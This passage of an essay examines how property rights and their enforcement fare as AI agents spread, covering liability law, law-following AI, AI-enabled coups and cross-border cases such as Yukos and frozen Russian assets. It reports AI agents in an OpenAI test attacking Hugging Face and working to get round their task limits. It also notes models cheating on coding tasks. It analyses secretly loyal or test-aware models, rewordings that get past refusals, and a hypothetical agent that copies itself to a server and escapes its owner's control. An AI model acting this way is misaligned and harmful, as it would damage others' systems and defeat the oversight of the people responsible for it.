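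These simulations are cheap to run and easy to repeat, which makes them useful for comparing rules. They are a poor way to estimate how often agents would steal in real life, because changing a few words in the prompt or the amount of food available can completely change the result. An agent may also treat the simulation as a game. Agents can make the opposite mistake too, as Mythos 5 did at Irregular when it treated a real organisation as part of a game.

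### What developers tell their models

Developers publish documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec. The first version, from 2024, used shoplifting as an example. The model should refuse to give tips to a would-be thief but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for, even though a thief could pretend to be a shopkeeper. Under a 2025 version, the model must not take illegal actions itself. An agent should also agree with its user on the limits of its work, including whether it may spend money or acquire resources.

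Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgment. It lists the rule of law and intellectual property among many values that Claude should weigh against each other. A handful of absolute prohibitions override this weighing, including those on attacking critical infrastructure and on helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over the economy. Ordinary theft is not on the list, so an owner's protection against a small trespass depends on how Claude weighs these values in each case.

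That division is sensible, since a rule against ever touching someone else's property would stop an agent from moving a neighbour's bin out of the road. But several million small, defensible trespasses could harm owners as much as one large one, and none would look serious enough on its own to be prohibited.

None of this guarantees how agents will behave. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI product, joined the attack on Hugging Face while the model's filters were off. The research model that led the attack isn't a fair test of rules written for products, because OpenAI never intended to release it. The task instructions allowed agents to use only the specified flaw, but the agents discussed this limit at length and worked hard to get around it.

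Law-following AI is designed to refuse unlawful orders, but that alone would not have been enough here because no human had ordered the attack. The agents received requests from each other and may have treated them as instructions, since OpenAI had trained some of them to collaborate with other agents in certain situations. Developers would also have to train a system to obey the law when it sets its own intermediate goals, and to check whether whoever instructs it has the right to.

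### Who pays for a trespass

A victim can't sue the software, so courts look for a person or company behind it to hold liable. According to Dickinson Wright's analysis, the Restatement of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. A company therefore can't escape liability by claiming that its AI agent acted on its own, the way a human employee might.

Intent is a bigger obstacle. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentionally entering a computer without authorisation and lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face and didn't know they had. A victim can instead argue that the company was negligent, or that the agent is a defective product. In 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed.

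Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026 to close this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, a company operating an agent would be liable if it knowingly ran one that recklessly caused damage by hacking. A developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. State and federal attorneys general could also go to court to block either company.

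In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. It could hardly deny having reason to know that they could hack, because it was testing their ability to do so. A court would have to decide whether its safeguards were reasonable, which could be difficult in an economy full of AI agents. METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate hearing that agents often do too much, too quickly, for people to supervise them in detail (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Companies already rely on AI systems to watch other AI systems, so a "reasonable safeguard" may come to mean a second AI system that most experts would have trusted.

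The proposal was still a bill in late November 2026, and its prospects are uncertain because President Trump has repeatedly rejected new rules for AI. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes a rival bill, Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

Some developers are trying to shift the cost of their AI's mistakes to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes one large provider's terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for those mistakes. Such a contract can't take away a third party's right to sue the developer, but it can determine whether the developer or the customer ultimately pays. If the customer pays and is a small business with few assets, the victim may recover very little while the developer, which is best able to make the agent safer, loses nothing.

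California's case against OpenAI relies on older law. The state argues that the company's testing was a public nuisance and that its statements about safety were deceptive. Attorney General Rob Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman replied that the state was singling out one company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

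California wants civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 together. If it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed, they would owe $88 million. The first sum would deter nobody in this industry. California is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits it made from unsafe practices, and either order could cost far more. The penalties would go to public funds, not to Hugging Face, whose chief executive has said he believes OpenAI had no malicious intent.

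### An agent with no owner

California knew whom to sue because OpenAI owned the agents. In *The OpenAI hacking case shows corporate liability can work*, Lopez (2026), who founded the AI Rights Institute, asks what would happen if nobody owned an agent. Lopez imagines an agent called Lucy that someone sets up with internet access and a cryptocurrency wallet. Lucy moves the money to a wallet that only it controls, copies itself to a rented server and keeps running there. Lopez concedes that nobody has documented such a case, but sees no technical barrier to one.

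Better records would help with agents whose owners are merely hard to find. In November 2026 the Linux Foundation launched a project called the Agent Name Service, which is meant to let people verify who is behind an agent, much as they can check who runs a website. A business could then refuse to deal with agents that aren't listed. The list would work like a land register, except that it would record who is responsible for the damage an agent does rather than who owns an asset. But an agent can trespass without identifying itself, and a thief could list his agent under a stolen name.

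Lucy would still depend on other people's property. The firm renting out the server could switch it off on a court's order, and would probably do so without one once payments stopped or complaints began. A stablecoin issuer could freeze Lucy's money. The developer of the underlying model might be liable under the Hawley-Murphy bill if it had failed to install reasonable safeguards, even though it never ran this copy.

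These remedies work while people who obey courts own the servers and issue the money. They would get weaker if Lucy made many copies and spread them across countries, or if the companies renting out servers were run by AI systems that would rather keep a paying customer. The victim would then have no one to hold liable, and would need an enforcer that could find the copies and shut them down.

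## When police, courts and armies rely on AI systems

A court order against a squatter, a company that won't pay or an AI agent without an owner has no effect until officials enforce it. Police officers and soldiers are armed and far outnumber the judges and ministers who direct them, so it isn't obvious why they obey. AI systems would obey for different reasons, which could make owners' property much more or much less secure.

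### Why officials enforce the law

During the oil crisis of 1973, Germany imposed a speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour. The economist Kaushik Basu, a former chief economist of the World Bank, asks why the new law would make a driver slow down. Economists usually answer that the fine makes speeding not worthwhile, but a driver pays the fine only if a police officer bothers to stop him. In his book *The Republic of Beliefs*, Basu complains that the usual theory treats officers as robots that automatically do what the law requires.

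His slides contain a game in which the enforcer also has a choice. The players are like two neighbours, who each decide whether to steal from the other, and a police officer, who decides whether to enforce the law. The numbers show how well each player does.

| | Officer looks away | Officer enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Neither steals | Neighbours 7 each, officer 0 | Neighbours 7 each, officer 1 |
| One steals | Thief 8, victim 1, officer 2 | Thief 6, victim 1, officer 1 |
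| Both steal | Neighbours 2 each, officer 2 | Neighbours 0 each, officer 1 |

Two outcomes are stable, meaning that no player gains by changing only his own choice. In one, neither neighbour steals and the officer enforces. In the other, both steal and the officer doesn't enforce, perhaps because the thieves bribe him.

Suppose a neighbour thinks the officer will enforce the law with probability r. Stealing from an honest neighbour brings him 8 − 2r on average, and honesty brings him 7, so he stays honest if r is more than one-half. The threshold is the same if the other neighbour is a thief. If the officer thinks both neighbours will be honest with probability q, he expects 2 × (1 − q) from looking away and 1 from enforcing, so he enforces if q is more than one-half. Each of them keeps to the law only if he expects the others to, so the same law can be followed by all of them or ignored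 by all of them. An article in ThePrint, an Indian news outlet, applies this reasoning to India, where many well-drafted laws have no effect because citizens, police and magistrates all ignore them.

Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, model a legal order with no officers, in which people deter wrongdoing by collectively refusing to deal with the wrongdoer. Suppose a merchant gains £100 by cheating a customer and loses £60 for every customer who leaves. He will cheat if only the victim leaves, but not if a second customer leaves too. People disagree about what counts as cheating, though, so the second customer needs a public standard to know when others will act. Hadfield and Weingast cite medieval Iceland, Gold Rush California and the merchant guilds of Europe as places that seem to have kept legal order without a central enforcer. The International Center for Law & Economics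 notes in a summary, also titled *What is Law?*, that the model proves only that such an order is possible.

In later work, Hadfield and Weingast criticise theories of law that assume a government able to punish, or people who like obeying rules. Such theories take for granted what they are supposed to explain. With AI, a developer might be able to build the obedient officer that economists used to assume. If that officer always enforces the law, r is 1, honesty is the better choice whatever the neighbour does, and the thieves' outcome disappears from Basu's game. But a developer could also build an officer that ignores all theft, or only theft by certain people. Owners would then depend less on what people expect of one another and more on how someone had set up the machine.

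### What AI does in courts and policing so far

AI systems have begun to prepare legal decisions, though a person usually still signs them. In 2025 the regulator of solicitors in England and Wales authorised Garfield, a law firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small debts through the courts. In November that year, the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. The system drafts a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews before issuing. Courts rarely reopen the merits of a case when they enforce an arbitrator's award, so any mistake the reviewer misses is likely to stand.

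Human review of AI-drafted court orders can be inadequate. In October 2025 two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged that their staff had used AI tools to draft orders that contained serious errors. The judges withdrew the orders after lawyers in the cases noticed the errors. If lawyers on both sides had relied on similar tools, the errors might have gone unnoticed.

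The body-camera maker Axon sells software that turns a camera's audio into a draft police report for the officer to correct and sign. A California law passed in 2025 makes police departments disclose the use of such software and keep the first draft, so that a defence lawyer can see what the officer changed. London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to pick wanted people out of crowds, but an officer decides whether to stop them. In Ukraine, some drones steer themselves over the last stretch to a target that a human operator has chosen.

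In all these cases a person can still say no. How much that protects owners depends on how many people an unlawful order needs.

### A hundred officers or one model

Suppose a minister orders an unlawful seizure of a family's land and needs at least 90 of his 100 officers to take part. Each officer has a 20% chance of refusing. These figures are invented, but they show how much the chance of success depends on whether the officers decide independently. If they do, 80 obey on average, and the chance that at least 90 obey is about 0.6%. If the minister replaces them with 100 copies of one AI model that also has a 20% chance of refusing, and the copies all obey or refuse together, the seizure has an 80% chance of success.

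| Who carries out the order | Chance that at least 90 obey |
|---|---|
| 100 people deciding independently | 0.6% |
| Ten unrelated AI models, ten copies of each | 38% |
| Two unrelated AI models, 50 copies of each | 64% |
| 100 copies of one AI model | 80% |

The average number of refusals is 20 in every row. Buying from several developers helps, but ten models are still far less safe than 100 people, because when one model obeys, all ten officers that run on it obey too.

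A shared disposition can also protect the family. If the single model refuses to carry out unlawful seizures 99.9% of the time, one in a thousand attempts succeeds, compared with about one in 175 for the human officers. To match those officers, the model has to refuse a little over 99.4% of the time.

An AI officer has to refuse unlawful orders very reliably if the minister can try again. Suppose each new wording of an order has an independent 1% chance of getting past the model's refusal. After 100 attempts, the minister has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A human officer would probably tell a journalist before receiving 100 versions of the same illegal order. An AI officer could also expose the minister if it had to report every unlawful order to a court, and if each report went out before he could delete it.

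The comparison is too favourable to human officers, who don't decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that soldiers in a coup mostly want to avoid fighting one another, so they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to capture a broadcasting station early and announce that they have won. This is Basu's game with higher stakes, and either side can win. In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

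Copies of a model don't behave identically. At least one agent declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. But a few refusals wouldn't stop a seizure that needs 90 out of 100 officers.

### How AI could help someone seize a state

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the most detailed account of how a small group could exploit this reliance. Forethought, a research institute, published it, and Filan (2025) interviewed Davidson about it at length in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The paper describes three dangers that could reinforce one another.

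The most direct danger is an AI workforce that openly obeys one leader. A president or general who replaces soldiers and civil servants with such systems no longer has to persuade thousands of people to go along with a coup. A second danger is secret loyalty. Someone at an AI developer could train a model to serve him while it appears to serve its users, and the model would pass every test not designed to detect this. If the army and the police then bought the model, they would be deploying systems loyal to him without knowing it. Models that help train their successors could also pass the loyalty on.

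The third danger is exclusive access. If one group has a much more capable system than everyone else, even for a few months, it could use the system to plan a coup, break into military computers or design weapons that no one else can match. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, setting rules against using AI for coups, giving several institutions access to the most capable systems, and dividing control of military AI so that nobody commands all of it.

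Property owners have an interest in preventing coups, because whoever seizes the state also controls the property registers and the courts. A new ruler might leave most property alone, but owners would then keep it only as long as the ruler allowed.

An official can also abuse AI systems without overthrowing the government. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical president in 2032 who is losing an election and orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The armed forces still have many human officers, but those who might have refused never hear about the order because she sends it through an AI adviser that can pass it directly to the agents. The military set up this channel so that the president could command its forces in a crisis if she couldn't reach the secretary of defense.

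In another of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, and the prisoner permanently loses part of his sight. In the United States he can sue a human warden for violating his constitutional rights, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf. Now suppose an AI system runs the prison and does the same thing. The prisoner can't sue the system, because it isn't a person in law, so there are no damages for the state to pay on its behalf. The staff who withheld the medicine were deceived by the note. In some states he can't sue the state itself either, which leaves him with nobody to sue. If a state's AI system wrongly seized someone's car or savings, the owner might have much the same problem.

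### AI that refuses unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues use the term "AI henchman" for a system that is loyal to its principal and breaks the law whenever doing so helps the principal. A henchman still obeys many laws, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit, because getting caught would hurt the principal. But the threat of prison doesn't deter it, and it won't betray the principal in exchange for a lighter sentence. People who would never hire a criminal might still like an agent that breaks a few minor laws for them, so O'Keefe and colleagues expect substantial demand for henchmen unless the law intervenes.

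O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, propose law-following AI, which serves its principal only within the law. This requires the law to give AI systems duties, but it doesn't require giving them rights. They think the case is strongest where a system exercises government power, and they want governments to verify before deployment that such a system will obey the law even when someone instructs it not to. The American government already applies a similar test to people, since a serious criminal record can keep someone out of the FBI and the armed forces.

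Law-following AI would restore the obstacle that human officers present to a would-be dictator. It would also protect ordinary owners from smaller abuses, such as a bailiff's system that takes goods without a valid order. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest some further safeguards:

- Courts could cancel contracts that a henchman tricked someone into signing, and set aside official decisions that came from one.
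- The government's own agents could refuse to deal with agents that nobody has certified as law-following.
- AI chips could refuse to run uncertified agents.

The first of these would help an owner who lost her property through an unlawful decision, but she would still need an enforcer to get it back. The drawback of the last, as with any licence to run, is that whoever issues the certificates can stop everybody's machines.

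Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds the legal half of the proposal easier than the technical half. The law can already place duties on entities that aren't full legal persons, and she cites an example from Spain. She is more doubtful that developers can make obedience last, since an agent might obey during testing and stop when supervision weakens. In the example above, the 99.9% refusal rate measured in testing may hold only for orders the model identifies as tests.

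### Which law, and who interprets it

Even if developers solve that problem, someone still has to choose which laws AI systems must obey. O'Keefe and colleagues think obedience to every law would be too burdensome, and give central parts of criminal and constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and trespass) as examples of what matters most. Those laws would cover theft and unlawful seizure. But failing to pay a debt is normally neither a crime nor a tort, so a company's finance system might obey all of them and still not pay the shareholder her dividend.

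A law-following system also needs a way to decide what the law means. It could rely on its own reading, but a very capable legal reasoner might reach conclusions that no court has accepted, and then act on them everywhere at once. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the system to predict what a court would decide. The prediction must leave out some facts that affect how cases turn out, such as whether the judge takes bribes or the president is likely to grant a pardon. This approach also works poorly for rules that bind the government but are unlikely to come before a court.

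Relying on courts concentrates power in a new way. If every system follows the latest ruling, one trial judge with an unusual theory of property could change the behaviour of every AI bailiff in the country overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from across the country. That would reduce the influence of any one judge, but people would have much more reason to put pressure on the panel than on an ordinary court. In August 2025 more than forty scholars met to work on the remaining questions. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) summarise their discussions without trying to state a consensus.

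Enforcing property rights gets harder when officials disagree about the law. In 1832 the United States Supreme Court held that the laws of Georgia had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did nothing to enforce it, and by the end of the decade soldiers had driven most of the Cherokee off their land. The American president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the rest of the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress could lawfully require the executive to use AI systems that would sometimes reject those interpretations.

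Suppose a minister seizes a factory, a court orders him to return it, and he insists the court has no authority. Human officers would split over whom to obey, and each would watch what the others did. A developer has to decide in advance what AI officers will do. If they follow the minister, the owner doesn't get her factory back despite winning in court. If they follow the court, she gets it back, but judges now command the police. If they do nothing until the dispute is settled, whoever has the factory keeps it. Inaction helps an owner who is still in possession but hurts one who has already lost her property, so a minister would have an incentive to seize first and argue later.

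An AI system can be no more law-abiding than the people who can retrain it. They could replace its software in an afternoon, whereas replacing a disobedient police force takes years and is hard to hide. Several institutions would therefore have to approve any change, and inspectors would have to check that the machines run the version they tested. Even then, a system that reliably refused unlawful expropriations would carry out lawful ones just as reliably.

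### Whether written rules would preserve the present order

One hopeful argument is that ordinary corporate caution will be mostly enough to keep AI systems enforcing property rights. Specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec contain roughly the instructions a company would give a good remote employee: serve customers well, obey the law and accept changes to the rules only from the proper people. A chief executive who wanted the models to serve him personally would have to get different rules past his safety staff, his shareholders and eventually the government. If AI progresses quickly from the level of a good employee to far beyond human ability, nobody will have much time to invent another arrangement. Money and property would then survive largely because the people in charge already have plenty of both and see no reason to replace the system.

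The most immediate objection is that models don't follow these documents reliably. For example, they cheat on programming tasks, although no specification tells them to. Defenders reply that training accidentally rewarded this cheating, and that their argument concerns a future in which developers have learned to make models follow the rules. The reply is reasonable, but it means the argument only describes what might happen to property if training succeeds, and gives no reason to expect that it will.

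Critics also point out that companies wrote these rules mainly for assistants that answer requests. The rules give less guidance for a system that could run a country, and a company might be embarrassed to publish detailed instructions for that case. This gap has narrowed, since Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control. A more important gap for owners is that the Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example by taking the law into their own hands. That is sensible for an assistant, but it means a model that won't steal a car need not stop anyone else from stealing it. Governments would need separate systems for police work, with their own rules, and the public might never see those rules.

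Control of the official specification is another weak point. An executive could arrange for the official version to be whichever one carries the company's digital signature, and quietly keep a copy of the signing key. Every step would look like routine administration until he signed a new version. Defenders answer that his staff could still expose him, and that OpenAI's safety researchers in particular have a record of quitting, criticising the company in public and founding competitors. That makes it very hard for an executive to do this alone. It is less reassuring if the company's leaders and a few senior officials agree to make the change together, since they are the people who are supposed to block it.

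In rough outline, one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario published in 2025, has a committee of technology executives and government officials approve every change to the AI systems' specification. Each member can read the others' conversations with the systems, so none can plot against the rest. Property survives, and people with the right investments become enormously rich, but even the richest rank below the few people who control the AI systems. Shareholders keep what the committee lets them keep, and the scenario gives them no way to enforce their claims against it.

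### The Mamluks

People can misuse obedient enforcers, but enforcers can also seize power for themselves, as the Mamluks did in medieval Egypt. Ayyubid sultans bought boys, mostly from the Turkic peoples north of the Black Sea, trained them as cavalry and then freed them to serve as elite soldiers. The boys had no relatives or allies in Egypt, which was supposed to make them loyal to the sultan who had raised them.

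Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a large Mamluk regiment that served him well until he died in 1249, in the middle of a war against French crusaders. His son Turanshah began promoting his own followers over his father's officers, and in 1250 a group of Mamluks killed him. Mamluks then ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

Medieval Egypt paid its soldiers with the right to collect revenue from a piece of land. Until 1250 the sultan granted these rights to the soldiers who guarded his state, but the soldiers then took power and granted them to one another. In 1315 a Mamluk sultan had the land surveyed again, redistributed the revenue and raised his own share from a sixth to five-twelfths. The leading soldiers could now decide how much existing claims to the state's main source of income were worth.

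Most people kept their houses and shops, although sultans sometimes confiscated the fortunes of rich officials and merchants. Judges went on hearing ordinary property cases, and the Mamluks also wanted working courts for themselves. A Mamluk's sons could not normally inherit his rank or land revenue, so many Mamluks put property into religious endowments to support their families and relied on judges to uphold the terms.

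The analogy with AI systems is loose. The Mamluks wanted wealth and feared losing their positions, and an AI enforcer may have neither motive. A sultan couldn't inspect a soldier's loyalty or alter it by retraining him, while developers can at least try to do both with a model. In other ways the sultans were better off than owners in an AI-run economy might be. Mamluk factions fought each other constantly, but copies of one model might not. The Mamluks also lived on what Egypt's farmers grew and its merchants traded, so ruining them would have cut off the Mamluks' own income. AI enforcers would not depend in this way on the people whose property they guarded if human labour earned little.

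## Assets beyond the reach of a court

Even an enforcer that always obeys the courts can act only where it has power. An English bailiff can seize a lorry in Leeds but has no authority to seize one in Lagos. To collect on a judgment, a creditor needs an enforcer who can reach the debtor, the asset or the custodian who holds the asset for the debtor. If all three are in countries that ignore the judgment, the creditor gets nothing until one of them moves to a country that enforces it.

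### Fifty billion dollars and some vodka trademarks

Yukos was Russia's largest private oil company until the state broke it up in the mid-2000s, after arresting its main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky. The state oil company Rosneft ended up with Yukos's main production unit at a discount of more than 60%, according to The Moscow Times' *British Court Allows Yukos Shareholders to Pursue Russian Assets in $65Bln Dispute* (2026).

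Three companies that held shares in Yukos brought claims under the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in energy. In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had unlawfully expropriated their shares and ordered it to pay just over $50 billion. This is the largest award in an investment treaty case, according to Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga*.

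Russia spent the next decade asking Dutch courts to cancel the awards, and finally lost in October 2025. Meanwhile, the English courts had put the shareholders' case on hold for eight years (WilmerHale, *Investor State Award Enforced Despite Bribery Allegation*, 2026). In March 2026 an English judge, Robert Bright, ruled that the shareholders could enforce the awards even if the company's original owners had paid bribes for their shares, as Russia alleged.

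With interest and penalties, the debt has passed $65 billion. By March 2026 the shareholders had collected about $1.9 million, mostly by selling vodka trademarks. That is about three cents for every $1,000 they are owed. Since 2014 the debt has grown by an average of roughly $3.5 million a day, which is more than they had collected in total.

Russia could pay, but its own courts won't force it to. Abroad, it has state immunity, which means that courts generally can't seize another country's public property. Immunity protects embassies and warships, and usually central bank reserves. The shareholders have to look for commercial property that the Russian state owns abroad and hasn't moved out of reach.

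In October 2026 England's Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security for its latest appeal because of a "real risk" that it wouldn't pay if it lost (Simson, 2026, *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit*). In November a federal court in Washington put the American case on hold, telling the shareholders that they "face the same hardship, with or without a stay" (Dreid, 2026, *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit*).

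### Russian reserves in Brussels

In the other case, Russia is the owner that can't get its property. Central banks keep part of their reserves in foreign bonds, which they usually hold through custodians. Russia's central bank held many of its bonds through Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds more than €45 trillion of securities for its clients. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the EU banned transactions involving the bank's reserves.

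Camer.be's *Avoirs russes* puts the Russian central bank's assets in the EU at €210 billion, about €185 billion of it at Euroclear. That is roughly three times the Yukos debt. Russia cannot use the assets while they are frozen, but immunity still prevents the Yukos shareholders from seizing them. Berliner Zeitung's *Streit um 200 Milliarden Euro* (2026) puts Euroclear's total for all sanctioned Russian assets, including those of other owners, at €204 billion at the end of September 2026.

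At first the freeze was an ordinary sanction, which EU governments had to renew unanimously every six months, so any one of them could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU added a longer-lasting ban on transfers, *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/2600* (2025). It rests on a treaty clause for economic emergencies, which requires only a qualified majority, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The ban lasts until Russia ends the war, pays Ukraine reparations and no longer poses a serious risk to the EU's economy. *From Security to Economics* (2025), an article by legal scholars on Verfassungsblog, argues that the measure is really foreign policy, so the EU had no power to adopt it under that clause. Russia's central bank is also challenging the regulation in the EU's General Court, according to Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its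 assets* (2026).

Under the regulation, Russia still has title to the assets, but it can't sell, spend or move them. When a bond matures, the cash stays at Euroclear, which invests it. Under the regulation, this cash doesn't belong to the central bank. The cash earned €3.6 billion in interest in the first nine months of 2026, and most of the profit goes to the EU to support Ukraine. The Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) puts the total paid so far at €8 billion.

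In May 2026 a Moscow court ordered Euroclear to pay Russia's central bank about €200 billion, and Euroclear lost a further appeal there in October. But the money is in Belgium, and the EU regulation forbids courts in the EU to give effect to such a judgment. Kommersant's *ЦБ оспорил в Суде ЕС ограничения на признание судебных решений России* (2026) reports that in July the EU also allowed its courts to forbid Russian claimants to enforce Russian judgments in any other country, with financial penalties for those who try. Without this measure, a court in a country friendly to Russia might seize Euroclear's property there. Euroclear is still exposed inside Russia, and in the first nine months of 2026 it set aside €162 million for claims in Russian courts.

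EU leaders have so far not taken the assets themselves. They considered using them for Ukraine in 2025, but Belgium's prime minister strongly objected, and they decided to borrow €90 billion jointly instead, according to The Brussels Times' *Interest earnings on frozen Russian assets decreased last year* (2026). Euroclear owes its client whatever it holds on the client's behalf. Euroclear's chief executive has said the company would go bankrupt if the assets were moved elsewhere and it still owed the debt.

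In October 2026 American envoys proposed putting some of the frozen Russian assets into a fund that Washington would oversee, but European delegates rejected the idea, according to Goel's *US proposes unfreezing Russian assets to revive Ukraine peace talks*. By early December using the assets was still the European Commission's least preferred option, and EU leaders were due to discuss them on 18 December.

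Nobody seriously disputes that Russia bought the bonds, but it can't use them because its custodian has to obey Belgium and the EU. The custodian's location has therefore mattered more than who holds title. The same could happen to an ordinary investor, such as the shareholder waiting for her dividend. If her broker holds foreign shares through a chain of custodians, any government with power over one of them can stop her payments. If AI systems ran the custodians, a government could do this to millions of people as easily as to one central bank.

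### When an AI-run firm moves abroad

A company can move its legal home, its computing and its factories separately. Its legal home is usually the easiest to move, and the law there largely determines what shareholders can demand.

In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a $56 billion pay package for Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, after a man who had owned nine shares sued. In June Tesla's shareholders voted to move its incorporation to Texas. A 2025 Texas law let companies require investors to hold up to 3% of the shares before suing directors on the company's behalf, and Tesla promptly set its minimum at 3%, a stake then worth more than $30 billion. Tesla did not have to move any factories, and its shareholders kept their shares. Delaware's Supreme Court later restored the pay package, but small shareholders still had less power to sue than before.

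Computing is also easy to move if chips are available at the destination. A firm could copy a two-terabyte AI model to another country in about 27 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second. To run the model there, the firm would have to rent or build a data centre, and a new one with its own power supply can take years to build.

Dwarkesh Patel worries that if democracies make AI too hard to use, for example through conflicting state laws, unlimited liability or outright bans, explosive growth could move to a country with low taxes and no controls or monitoring. He thinks America could lose relative influence within decades, as China did between 1500 and 1900. He also thinks the shift would be hard to reverse, because firms, skills and capital attract more of the same. He points out that sub-Saharan Africa was richer per person than China in 1960 but couldn't now copy China's industries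 even with ideal policies.

Patel's warning is part of a wider case for giving AI systems a stake in existing law. He thinks humans start in a strong bargaining position because they have the chips, the factories and the money to buy what AI firms produce. A firm could in theory build a new industrial base in the desert, but it would grow faster by leasing car plants and buying electricity from people who already have them. Patel expects firms that do this to outcompete those that move beyond the law's reach, as long as the rules aren't too burdensome.

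The need for advanced chips is probably the strongest of these restraints, because only a few companies can make them. Smugglers get around American export controls, but a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city is harder to hide than a few thousand chips. A firm that sells to customers in rich countries also needs banks there to process its payments, which courts can seize. A private firm can't normally claim state immunity, so its creditors would find it easier to collect than the Yukos shareholders did, as long as the firm kept some property within a court's reach.

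These restraints could weaken as the firm grows. Suppose English investors own 20% of an AI-run firm worth £100 million, which has moved to a country whose courts ignore shareholders. England threatens to ban the firm's products unless it respects their stake. If access to English customers is worth £50 million to the firm, whoever runs it is better off respecting the £20 million stake. But if the firm grows a hundredfold abroad while its English business stays the same size, the stake is worth £2 billion and access to England is still worth £50 million. Whoever runs the firm would then gain by seizing the stake and giving up the English market.

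Several large countries acting together would have more leverage than England alone. But they would have to keep cooperating for as long as the investors wanted their money, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal with the firm.

Moving somewhere with weak courts is risky for the firm too. A government that lets it ignore foreign shareholders can also take its servers, and the firm would have no reliable court in which to challenge the seizure. The owners of Yukos, a Russian oil company, had little protection when their own government turned against it. An AI-run firm could avoid this danger if it had enough influence over its host's government and police, but its foreign investors would then be even worse off.

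Patel's argument gives governments a reason to keep their rules light so that firms stay. But a government that drops its taxes and controls to keep firms ends up with an untaxed, uncontrolled economy at home instead of abroad. Keeping a firm in the country helps owners only if the firm can still lose a case in court.

### Property in space

No state has territory in space. Under Article II of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation" by claim of sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. More than 110 countries are parties to the treaty, including the United States, Russia and China.

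Article II of the Outer Space Treaty mentions only national claims, so a few lawyers have argued that private people can still own land on the Moon. Most lawyers disagree, because a private title to land needs a state to recognise it. The treaty also requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space.

Gregory Nemitz, an American, tested whether a private person could own an asteroid. He had registered a claim to the asteroid Eros on a website, and when a NASA probe landed there in 2001, he sent the agency a $20 parking bill. NASA refused to pay, and an American court dismissed his lawsuit because he couldn't show that he had any property right in the asteroid.

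A company can own what it removes from an asteroid more easily than the asteroid itself. In 2015 the United States passed a law that entitles its citizens to possess, use and sell space resources they have obtained, subject to the country's international obligations. The law also disclaims US sovereignty over any celestial body. Supporters compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns the fish it catches but not the water. Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have similar laws.

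The Artemis Accords, a set of principles that the United States and seven other countries first signed in 2020, likewise state that extracting resources isn't in itself national appropriation. They also provide for temporary "safety zones", in which countries are supposed to notify each other and coordinate to avoid interfering with each other's work. More than 50 countries have signed, but Russia and China haven't, and the accords aren't legally binding. Nobody has to stay out of a safety zone, and no guard would remove anyone who entered.

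No international body enforces mining claims in space. The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states that accept its jurisdiction, and it has no police. National courts can act against companies with offices, bank accounts or launch sites on Earth. If one American company took another's lunar ice, an American judge could order it to pay. If a Chinese company took it, the American company might have to search for Chinese assets abroad, as the Yukos shareholders search for Russian ones.

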